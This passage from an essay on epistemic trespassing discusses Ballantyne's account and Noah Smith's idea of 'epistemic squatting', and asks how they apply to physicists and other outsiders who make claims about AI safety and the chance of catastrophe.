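### Who decides

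In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to decide where one field ends and another begins. Ballantyne, relying on the judgment of philosophers of religion, lists the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on religion. Smith points out that Dawkins had by then written mainly about religion for at least a decade, and asks why philosophers should own the subject. He uses the term *epistemic squatting* for when a group of people cite and promote one another until the public accepts them as experts, even if they know little.

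One of Smith's examples of squatting is string theory, which he says won near-universal acclaim while its supporters kept promising tests that never came. Ganguli, a physicist who moved into AI, took his doctorate in it. Another example is the "freshwater" school of economists, who in his view dominated their subject with unrealistic models and gave bad advice after the 2008 financial crisis. People who follow LeCun's advice to listen to economists therefore still have to work out which ones to listen to.

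Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. He cites an experiment in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable, and each group had more novel ideas for the other groups than for its own. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) likewise argues that some important scientific discoveries depended on trespassers. These are good reasons to let outsiders in, but they don't much weaken Ballantyne's position, because he already accepts that outsiders may investigate. Novel ideas still need testing. With KANs, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues brought an old theorem into network design, and other researchers then found out where it helped.

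Smith's question about who decides is harder to answer. Insiders have an interest in keeping outsiders away, and according to Watson's *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025), the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Ballantyne's easement has a similar problem, which he leaves open. A trespasser cannot easily tell whether the expert who approves of her work represents the field. A physicist at Anthropic who checks his forecast with colleagues will mostly be asking people who also believe in scaling.

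Smith observes that the squatters were exposed mostly by scholars in adjacent fields, whose criticisms became effective once they published them for non-experts. In AI, the closest equivalents are independent groups that can repeat a fit or score a dated forecast. They can do this well for loss curves and fairly well for forecasts of what AI will do within a year, but nobody can do it yet for the probability of catastrophe.

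### A field with few insiders

AI safety is harder to judge because few people have worked in it for long. If nobody has enough evidence to answer a question, nobody meets Ballantyne's standard, and there may seem to be no field to trespass on. Physicists could then make any claim about how a superintelligence would behave without trespassing.

But that conclusion doesn't follow from Ballantyne's account. A field can contain open questions, and he says experts can tell what their field knows from what it doesn't. In a young field, the insiders are the people who can accurately say what is still unknown. A physicist who gives a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe without saying which parts of the calculation are guesses is not an insider in this sense, and neither is a computer scientist who says the chance is zero. Both may still do useful research on the question.

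*Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in other fields had different responsibilities towards COVID-19 than towards older scientific questions. Conduct that would be irresponsible in a discussion of vaccination might have been obligatory in the pandemic. Similarly, a physicist who sees a flaw in a safety argument that few people have checked probably ought to say so, even without years of experience in the field. But that duty would not entitle her to make a confident forecast of her own.

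A researcher in a new field can also have an insider's experience without enough evidence to answer its questions. The safety research that physicists have joined includes claims that other people can test, such as Nanda and colleagues' account of how a network adds. Other claims concern systems that nobody has built. Steven Byrnes, who studies the motives of a future brain-like AI, has had time to learn the relevant neuroscience and get to know the other people in the field, so he is an insider by the standard of experience. But Ballantyne also asks for enough evidence to answer reliably or responsibly, and experience can't give Byrnes a track record of predictions about a machine that does not exist.
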